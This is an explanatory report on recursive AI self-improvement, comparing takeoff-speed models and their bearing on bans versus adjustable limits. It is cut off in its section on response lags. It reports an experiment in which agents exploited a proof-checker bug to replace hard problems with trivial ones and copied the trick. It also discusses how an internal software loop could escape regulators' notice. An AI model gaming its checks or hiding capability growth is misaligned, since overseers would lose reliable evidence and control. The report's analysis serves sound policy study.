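# How beliefs about takeoff speed shape the choice between banning and gradually limiting AI self-improvement

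## What do takeoff speed, bright lines and graduated limits mean?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems make better AI systems, which are then better at making the next ones. This is already partly routine at the large AI companies, where models write most of the code for the next model and run many of the experiments behind it. Governments and companies disagree about whether to forbid the process beyond some point or restrict it by degrees. People's positions tend to depend on the takeoff speed they expect, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

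### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Its training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text and code, and a training program adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers (its weights) to gradually improve its predictions. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem, a checker scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

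Researchers test ideas on smaller models before they commit months of chip time to a full-size run. They might try a new mixture of data, a changed network design or a different way of scoring answers. The chips and running time that these tests need are called experiment compute. Evaluations come last and measure what the finished model can do, where it fails and how dangerous it might be. The company uses the results to decide whether to release the model.

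AI now contributes to all of this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes it as routine engineering for models to train on data they generated themselves and to rewrite the software around them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, and it could match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else had specified. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

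People still decide what AI research to pursue. Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's ability to decide which goals are worth pursuing, and at OpenAI people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Long Yue (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI sorts the work into six kinds: deciding what to do, designing the study, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Agents (models that act on their own over many steps) did more of all six in August than in January, but high-level planning made up only a small share of their output. This share is a weak measure of influence, because OpenAI counts output in fragments of text and a decision takes fewer words than a program. Still, it fits both companies' accounts of who decides.

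### Recursive self-improvement, from 1965 to now

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that the design process has to repeat, which Good left implicit. The first system has to build a second, the second a third, and so on.

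Good's argument leaves open how long each round of improvement takes and whether later rounds are as easy as the first. A machine could design a better machine, but the next improvement could be so much harder that progress slows. Whether the gains keep pace with the difficulty is a mathematical question about the returns to research. One can therefore accept all of Good's premises and hold almost any view about takeoff speed.

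Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. Forethought applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic first defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, but elsewhere calls the same thing "full recursive self-improvement", which suggests that the company also needs a term for the partial kind. "Full" is a convenient label for the end point, where the loop needs no human work.

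Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of self-improvement by who checks the changes. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human "on" the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite drives the improvement, while people audit the results and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes. Nearly all the papers in their survey belong to the middle group. They also distinguish systems that improve against a fixed outside standard from those that also rewrite the standard, and call only the second kind of self-improvement "open-ended".

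The difference between these definitions matters to anyone drafting a law. A ban on recursive self-improvement in Forethought's sense would outlaw the way every leading laboratory already works, while a ban in Anthropic's stricter sense would not stop anything for now.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. AI can improve software (training methods, data and other techniques that need no new hardware), design better chips, and, with robots, build more chip factories. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a factory takes years. A software-only loop is recursive self-improvement through better software alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed. It worries people most because it has the shortest delays and involves no visible construction.

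### When it starts, how fast it runs, and whether it starts suddenly

Arguments about takeoff often confuse three separate matters, one of which is the start date. A loop could begin in 2027 and take fifteen years, or begin in 2045 and take six months, so believing that advanced AI is near doesn't commit someone to a view about speed. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy separates the two by measuring from a level of ability instead of a date. It considers how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them.

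Suddenness concerns whether progress jumps, and a process can become extremely fast without a jump. Forethought sketches a "gradual" scenario in which AI progress begins at about its 2020–2024 pace, held back by the time it takes to make chips and build factories, and accelerates until AI capability doubles every few months or faster. In its "bumpy" scenario, software progress speeds up sharply, then slows after roughly a thousandfold gain. The gradual path might well reach a higher level of capability. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the truly sudden case as one in which a single key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, with no intermediate stages. According to the essay, Davidson dislikes the usual vocabulary because a "slow takeoff" can be fast.

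According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Few people in the current debate use "slow" to mean a period anywhere near that long.

Two writers shaped the debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, set out the fast view in 2008. *Hard Takeoff* centres on a comparison with a bond. If an investor puts in a constant sum and spends the interest, total earnings grow steadily, but they compound if the interest is reinvested. Technology so far has come from human brains that stayed much the same while they worked. Yudkowsky argued that once the improver is itself improving, the process should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", his word for an explosive rise in capability. A moderate pace would need diminishing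 returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

Readers objected at the time that Yudkowsky could hardly rule out a moderate takeoff speed when he declined to predict the curve in numbers. He answered that the rates humans consider moderate are a narrow band among all possible rates, so the actual rate is more likely to fall outside it. That argument has some force if nothing ties the self-improvement loop to human timescales. But another commenter under the same post pointed out that people would do all the early work of improving the AI, and that it would depend on the human economy for some time afterwards. The three-month training run is a current example of such a tie to human timescales.

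In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post from the same debate, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not need a takeoff of one week and would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he had a single project in mind, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard-of. By then they were arguing about who would notice the AI, and when. For a regulator, the corresponding quantity is the response lag, or the time from the first sign of acceleration to a binding limit that laboratories obey.

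Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the gradual view its standard form in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018). He argues that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build than the AI itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. That version would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast as the later one would. Takeoff would therefore show up in the economy before it reached its peak.

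Under Christiano's test, as AI Impacts quotes him, takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise any economy that doubled in a single year would pass the test automatically. If growth went from 3% to 100% without such a four-year interval in between, takeoff would count as fast.

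So in a "slow" takeoff, the world economy would already be growing about six times as fast as it does at 3% a year, and still accelerating. In Yudkowsky's picture, output instead stays close to its old trend while AI improves in laboratories, and then one system crosses a threshold. On Bostrom's scale, both Yudkowsky's two-year FOOM and a takeoff that spends four years on its first big doubling are "moderate". The two views differ less in how long takeoff lasts than in how much the world would see beforehand.

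World output is also a poor signal for regulators, because self-improvement could be well under way inside a laboratory before it affected any national statistic. Anthropic argues that even full recursive self-improvement would not by itself imply an immediate change in how industry produces goods or how markets work. However intelligent AI became, for example, learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, and elections still could not be held sooner than a constitution allows.

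### Two kinds of limit

A bright line is a fixed prohibition on a defined activity, set in advance and applied without weighing individual cases. A graduated limit is a restriction that can be tightened or loosened as evidence comes in, such as a cap, a waiting period or a staged permission. They differ in what triggers them, what they allow by default, who may change them, and how quickly.

Suppose a laboratory has a thousand researchers and one large data centre, and could face either of two rules on training models that AI agents designed without human work. The first rule forbids such training. The second allows it on up to 10% of the laboratory's chips, and a regulator can change that percentage.

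| | Bright line | Graduated limit |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | The law taking effect, whether or not anyone has seen acceleration | The regulator's reading of quarterly reports on how fast the laboratory's models improve |
| Allowed by default | No training of models that agents designed alone; all other work | Training such models on up to 10% of the chips; all other work |
| Who may change it | The legislature, by passing a new law | The regulator, by issuing an order |
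| How fast | A year or more | Thirty days |

Suppose that in March the laboratory's agents design a successor on their own, and the design does very well in small tests. Under the first rule, the company may not train it, regardless of the test results. Under the second, the company trains a version on a tenth of its chips and reports what happened. By early summer, the regulator could have cut the cap to zero or raised it to half.

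Bright lines and graduated limits differ in how much a later decision-maker can reopen. Neither is inherently stricter, because a graduated limit set at zero stops as much as a ban for as long as it stays there, and a bright line around a very remote activity may constrain nobody.

Many real rules combine bright lines with graduated limits. Forethought lists possible restrictions on self-improvement, including careful monitoring, monthly speed limits on capability, enforced pauses at set levels of ability, and bans on particular methods. An enforced pause has a fixed start, but when it ends may be a matter of judgment. Anthropic holds that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A legislature can also write a complete ban that takes effect only after a trigger, which is an observation agreed beforehand to change which rule applies. Or it can let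 a regulator adjust a cap, but set a ceiling that the cap may never exceed.

One view ties this choice to takeoff speed. It holds that if self-improvement will run as a fast loop, governments should draw a bright line before the loop begins, and that if progress will be gradual, they should set an adjustable limit and move it as evidence comes in.

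## Can AI research speed itself up without more chips?

A software-only loop speeds up if better software adds research labour faster than further improvements get harder to find. Most forecasts of the loop are variations on one simple economic model that compares these two rates.

### The basic model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers of a given ability a fixed stock of chips can run. If a new technique halves the computation each researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many, and A doubles. A change that makes the researchers smarter also doubles A if it helps as much as having twice as many of them.

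Let C be the cumulative effort that has gone into improving software, counted in researcher-years. The model assumes that

A = C^r

where r is the returns to software research. Each time cumulative effort doubles, software doubles r times. With r at 2, doubling the effort quadruples A. With r at 0.5, effort has to quadruple before A doubles.

Doubling A therefore requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). This is true at every stage, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.

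Up to this point it makes no difference who does the research. Once AI does all of it, the effort going in each month is proportional to A, because A is the number of researchers. After a doubling, twice as many researchers face a task 2^(1/r) times as large. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is exactly 1, the task grows as fast as the workforce and the pace stays constant. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. The differences add up over ten doublings, which together improve software about a thousandfold:

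| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Length of ten doublings, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 2.7 |

If the first doubling took a month, the thousandfold improvement would take just over six months at r = 1.2 and almost four and a half years at r = 0.7.

For any r above 1, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that infinitely many fit into a finite time, about nine months at r = 1.2. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Some factor the model leaves out would stop the process first, though perhaps only after software had improved a great deal.

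### What r might be

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. They could use data from human research because the same relation between effort and software should hold whether humans or AI do the work. For algorithms in general, efficiency on large problems improved by about 28% a year at the median, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%. That puts r at around 4, though Eth and Davidson distrust this figure.

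They give more weight to a study of image recognition by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to train an image recogniser to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

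Eth and Davidson then raise their best guess to between 1 and 4, because training efficiency doesn't include new abilities or gains from techniques applied after the main training run. But researchers made this progress while their supply of chips was growing quickly, which may explain some of it. In a software-only loop the chip supply stops growing, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2. That range leaves open whether the loop speeds up at all, though they judge acceleration "at least decently likely".

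Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in their review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a newer and somewhat higher estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The review's co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

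All these estimates assume that software progress follows a power law in cumulative effort. Eth and Davidson support this mostly by analogy with transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell for decades by a steady proportion each time cumulative production doubled. They name this assumption as one of the more likely sources of an error that would overturn their analysis.

Software progress can start fast even if r is below 1. In one of their examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. By their rough comparison, AI now gains a similar amount each year from software and chips combined, but the thirtyfold gain would come when AI could already do all of its own research.

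### Two objections that Eth and Davidson answer

One objection is that testing new ideas requires chips. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software lets each test use less computation, so a fixed stock of chips can run more tests. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Plentiful AI labour could remove bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. Research might also move towards work that needs little computation, such as writing better instructions for existing models.

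The other objection is that training a new model takes months, however clever its designers are. The reply is that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut a run to a third of its length and still train the model with ten times as much effective computation. Companies also choose how long their runs last, and they would have reason to choose shorter ones in a fast race. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

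The answer on retraining is convincing for the first few rounds, since a training run doesn't have to last three months. It is weaker as an argument for unlimited acceleration, which would require every run to be shorter than the last.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Thomas Houlden extended the model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In the basic model, twice as many researchers produce twice as much research. In practice they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. The extended model therefore adds an exponent, p, for how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. Each software doubling then takes

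2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. With their central value of 0.3 for p, doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 23%.

This weakens both the speedup and the slowdown, so a loop that speeds up and one that slows down differ much less than the basic model implies. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% in the basic model. If r stays constant, ten doublings take about 8.6 times as long as the first at r = 1.2 and about 15 times as long at r = 0.7.

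Davidson and Houlden ran a simulation that drew its inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress when AI takes over the research | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress, at the recent rate, before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent for parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

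Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 by adjusting Epoch's estimate of 1.4. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields smarter models, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute stops growing, and to 1.7 because larger machines would no longer open up new, easy discoveries. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because returns worsen before full automation arrives. Each step changes r by more than the 0.2 gap between 1.2 and 1. Without the doubling for smarter models, the same adjustments would give an r of about 0.6. The median reasonably summarizes their judgment, but it is poor evidence that r is above 1.

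Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their economic model gives an immediate speed-up of about 15 times, and surveys of small numbers of AI researchers imply between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

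In the simulation, the loop has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These are years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to chips, so making three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

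The 60% depends less on r than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so three years of AI progress, which equals six years of software progress, is 24 doublings. An eightfold speed-up cuts each doubling to about 11 days, so 24 of them take nine months even if the pace then stays constant. Ten years of AI progress is 80 doublings, which would take two and a half years at that pace. To finish them in one year, the loop has to accelerate for a long time or start out much faster. Someone who thinks r is slightly below 1 therefore has much more reason to doubt the ten-year result than the three-year one.

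Davidson and Houlden also tested two variants. Requiring every new model to go through training again changed the results by only a percentage point or two. Starting from today's AI and letting its contribution grow over five years left the chance of three years of progress in one year at about 60%, but raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%. They suggest this increase occurs because the variant starts further from the limits of software and uses a higher r. They call the analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

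### Can research labour replace experiment compute?

Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing experiment compute, though with diminishing returns. Sceptics reject this assumption. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input replaces another, and Davidson and Houlden set it at 1. If it is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps research output however many researchers there are.

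In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude that if the elasticity is above 1, a software-only explosion depends on whether AI labour grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If the elasticity is below 1, one could happen only if new improvements became easier to find as software advanced. But then a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, so an elasticity below 1 nearly rules out a software-only explosion.

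The elasticity estimate uses data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, 27 company-years in all. Over that period, researchers' wages rose sharply relative to the price of computation. If companies responded by using much more computation per employee, that would suggest they could substitute computation for researchers.

The answer depends on how one measures computation. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58 when they use the raw amount, which makes an explosion plausible. But experiments may need to be near the scale of the leading models to be informative, and those models have grown enormously. When Whitfill and Wu instead count the near-frontier experiments a company could run, their estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero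 would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption also determines the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computation differently.

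Eth and Davidson's point that experiments will need less computing power is weak if the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones. A better algorithm makes the small test and the leading model more powerful in equal proportion, so the same chips can still run only the same number of near-frontier tests. Their point about learning from small models is stronger, but only if the method keeps improving. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from tests at a thousandth of full scale, it can run a thousand times as many, but that is a one-time gain. To keep speeding up without more chips, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests. The GPT-4 example shows that extrapolation works for some properties of a model, but it is little evidence of how far the method can improve.

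Chan and colleagues similarly find that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the leading models, but nobody knows whether they must. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a laboratory also needs computation to run its AI researchers and to train the next model. If its stock of chips is fixed, using more of them for either purpose leaves fewer for experiments to test ideas.

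### Harder ideas, unreliable feedback and physical limits

Ideas get harder to find. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that keeping up the historical pace of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The Google DeepMind team argues that AI could make such an increase much easier, because training 18 times as many people takes years and costs a great deal, while running 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher could take hours if the chips are available. But extra copies supply only more thinking, and they would still have to run experiments.

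The value of r already includes this difficulty, so a sceptic cannot count it again. The remaining question is how fast r falls. Davidson and Houlden assume that it declines steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress slows from then on.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient AI training could become by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and they suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28. This suggests that training could become ten thousand times as efficient before it matched human learning. They add several more factors of ten because human learning is far from optimal. For example, people spend little of their time on relevant study and cannot copy knowledge directly between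 brains. These figures are guesses, which Davidson and Houlden single out as a massive uncertainty. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement.

A closed loop also needs a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues argue that self-improvement may stall or degenerate if evaluation cannot keep up, because AI systems under pressure to score well find flaws in the test. They describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. In a self-improvement loop, such cheating could raise scores with each generation without improving real ability, which is a reason to be cautious about treating rising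 scores as evidence of an explosion.

AI research is less exposed to this than most fields because many of its results can be measured, such as whether a program runs faster. Chan and colleagues note that agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helped, while progress in areas such as biology may depend on slower and noisier feedback from the real world. Some agents in the conference experiment also reported the cheating, so AI might help with the checking. But Genewein and colleagues know of no practical test for general ability far above the human level, where people can no longer judge the answers themselves.

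Physical limits matter less to a software-only loop than to AI progress as a whole. If AI needs physical experiments to form truly new concepts, its understanding of the world could grow only as fast as experimental science. But most experiments in AI research run on chips, so the loop could make AI much better at programming and mathematics while other abilities lagged behind.

### The time each round takes

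A laboratory has to design, train, check and deploy each AI system before the next round of improvement can begin, whereas the basic model treats improvement as continuous. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement. Capability can grow towards infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then, so the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, this can't happen, however large the improvement in each round.

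Suppose each round of self-improvement doubles capability but takes at least a month. Capability can then double at most 12 times a year, which is about a 4,000-fold increase. That is extremely fast, but it is steady exponential growth rather than growth that heads to infinity at a fixed date. Ord considers this kind of path likely, with progress accelerating while AI replaces slow human steps, settling at a fast and steady rate, and then levelling off as software approaches some limit.

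Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot determine what happens later. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% fits both a curve that leads to an explosion and one that never does. In Ord's equations, r is the power of A that sets the rate of progress, which equals 2 − 1/r in this report's notation. The two versions of r cross 1 at the same point, so they give the same threshold for the loop to speed up, but their values are not interchangeable.

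Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of the loop from its speed. His model has a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = closure × gain ÷ hardening

Gain is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Closure is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, human review and integration. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. When R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and when it is below 1, the effect fades.

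In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the gain starts at 3, closure at 50% and hardening at 2, so R is 0.75. If closure alone rose to 90%, R would be 1.35 and the loop would amplify itself. The laboratory would have become better at turning the AI's suggestions into the next model, without the AI becoming more capable. This could happen with people still involved at many points.

The delay between an improvement and the better system it leads to limits how fast the amplification can go. With R at 1.35 and a delay of six months, the effect of an advance can grow by at most 35% every six months, however many researchers the laboratory runs. In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or money would speed up research without changing R. Progress can therefore be fast even if the loop isn't amplifying itself, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold can look like ordinary progress.

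Burtsev gives scenarios for how long AI would take to go from matching people across a broad range of tasks to far exceeding them. It takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years with weak feedback (where R never reaches 1), and less than six months with very strong feedback. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so he chose values to illustrate different outcomes. The range gives a fair idea of how much the answer depends on that strength. He also finds that laboratories can amplify one another's progress even if each has an R below 1, provided improvements spread easily between them.

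### How gradual automation can end in a jump

Most of the calculations above start when AI can do all of the research. Before then, people still do part of it. Suppose that AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it k times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) for the human part and f/k for the automated part, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

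| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

When AI does half of the work, making the AI faster hardly helps, because people still need half of the original time. Near full automation, small increases in AI's share matter a great deal. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, raising its share from 99% to 100% doubles the pace of research.

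If the automation of research advanced by ten percentage points a year, research would be twice as fast after five years, nine times as fast after nine, and a hundred times as fast after ten. AI would improve smoothly throughout, but someone who extrapolated from the first five years would badly underestimate the speed-up in the tenth.

The formula is just as useful to sceptics. If people still do a tenth of the work, research can be at most ten times as fast. Waiting also limits the speedup. If training runs that AI cannot shorten take up a fifth of every project, research can be at most five times as fast. The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate, in which case the final ten percentage points could take much longer than a year. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest of the work.

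The loop itself may also shrink the human share. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another. In this model, better technology lets AI do more research on the same chips and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do, so human labour becomes less of a bottleneck as AI improves. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it can't show whether chips would become the next bottleneck.

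The formula also leaves out how people adapt. They might spend less time on slow human steps once the automated ones are quick, or more time checking what AI produces. Davidson and Houlden add that partial automation would use up some of the easy discoveries before full automation, which would make the final jump smaller.

### What each conclusion assumes

Anyone who expects a long, accelerating explosion has to believe that four conditions will hold. The returns to research (r) must stay above 1 over many doublings on a fixed stock of chips. Small experiments must keep getting more informative about large models. AI must take over nearly all of the work, including choosing what to pursue. Its tests of progress must also stay reliable after people can no longer check them. Historical estimates of r are evidence only about the first condition, and they come from a period when chips were becoming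 more plentiful.

A single serious bottleneck could keep AI progress slow, but only if it takes effect early. If human work limited research to ten times its present speed, there would be no explosion in the mathematical sense, but AI would still progress far faster than it does now. The same is true if r is slightly below 1 and full automation brings a large immediate speed-up. A slow outcome therefore also requires a modest initial speed-up, which is most plausible if research depends on near-frontier experiments that more labour cannot replace.

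Both sides also assume a fixed stock of chips, which is convenient but unrealistic because companies are still adding chips quickly. More chips would ease the bottleneck on which the sceptical case relies most. The resulting progress would be limited by how fast companies can build and fill data centres, so it need not be explosive. But Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year, along with many of the same dangers.

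## Why does expecting a fast loop favour an early bright line?

The case for banning self-improvement early is mostly about timing. It has five premises:

1. Once AI does nearly all AI research, software could improve many times over within months.
2. Governments would need longer than that to notice the acceleration, agree on a limit and make laboratories obey it.
3. The faster the loop runs, the more a laboratory or country gains by ignoring a limit.
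4. Some of the harm done in the meantime would be permanent.
5. A fixed prohibition is easier to commit to than an adjustable limit, and a breach is easier to see.

If all five hold, governments should draw a bright line before the loop begins.

### How much happens during the response lag

Suppose AI has just taken over the research, the first doubling of software takes one month, and the response lag is six months. In the basic model each doubling takes q = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so n doublings take

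(1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

months. At r = 1.2, about nine doublings fit into the six months, and software improves roughly 600-fold before a limit takes hold. At r = 0.7, just under four fit, for a gain of roughly 14-fold.

| Response lag | Software improvement at r = 1.2 | Software improvement at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 11-fold | 5-fold |
| 6 months | 600-fold | 14-fold |
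| 9 months | 30-billion-fold | 27-fold |

The figure of 30 billion is a sign that the model has broken down, because at r = 1.2 a nine-month lag is close to the point where the model predicts infinite progress. The figure of 600 is probably also too high, since r would fall as software approached its limits, perhaps well before the sixth month.

The contrast between 600 and 14 is also specific to the basic model. In Davidson and Houlden's extended model, which allows for duplicated work, the same six months yield gains of about 100-fold at r = 1.2 and about 30-fold at r = 0.7. The response-lag argument therefore depends on a fast start and can hold even if the loop doesn't keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson, in their Forethought paper, put the doubling time of AI software at about six months in early 2025 and guess that full automation might cut it to a month or two. At the early 2025 pace,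 a six-month lag would allow only one doubling.

The 600-fold figure for software improvement measures research labour, and danger does not rise in proportion to it. The model can't predict which abilities will appear or when. A laboratory might get the full gain and still have no system that could break into a well-defended network, or it might have one after the second doubling.

Six months is only an illustration, but it doesn't look long given events in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had deep access to Anthropic and still spent months measuring how much AI speeds up research there. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, though the company had said only that it might do so imminently. Those months went on measurement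 alone, before anyone had to agree on a rule or enforce it. A government with inspectors and legal powers already in place could respond much faster, which is a reason to create them early whichever kind of limit they enforce.

### What outsiders would see

Intelligence agencies can spot a very large data centre from its size and power supply, but a software-only loop could run inside an existing one, leaving them nothing new to spot. Companies may also keep their most capable models internal at first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that an internal intelligence explosion could let a company accumulate power undetected. Rules that rely on counting chips would go out of date quickly, so Eth and Davidson want regulators to follow companies' research and test the models they use internally. Even the developers might not notice when the loop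 takes off. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, points out that training runs regularly produce abilities that surprise developers.

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is an early argument that better evidence wouldn't solve this. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks fear of looking foolish holds people back more than doubt about the fire does. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone hears it and knows that leaving is now acceptable. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but nothing that works like an alarm,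 since someone could always explain each new sign away.

He adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These cases are hand-picked, and it would be just as easy to list breakthroughs that experts expected too early. The essay was also about when to start AI safety research, not when to pass a law.

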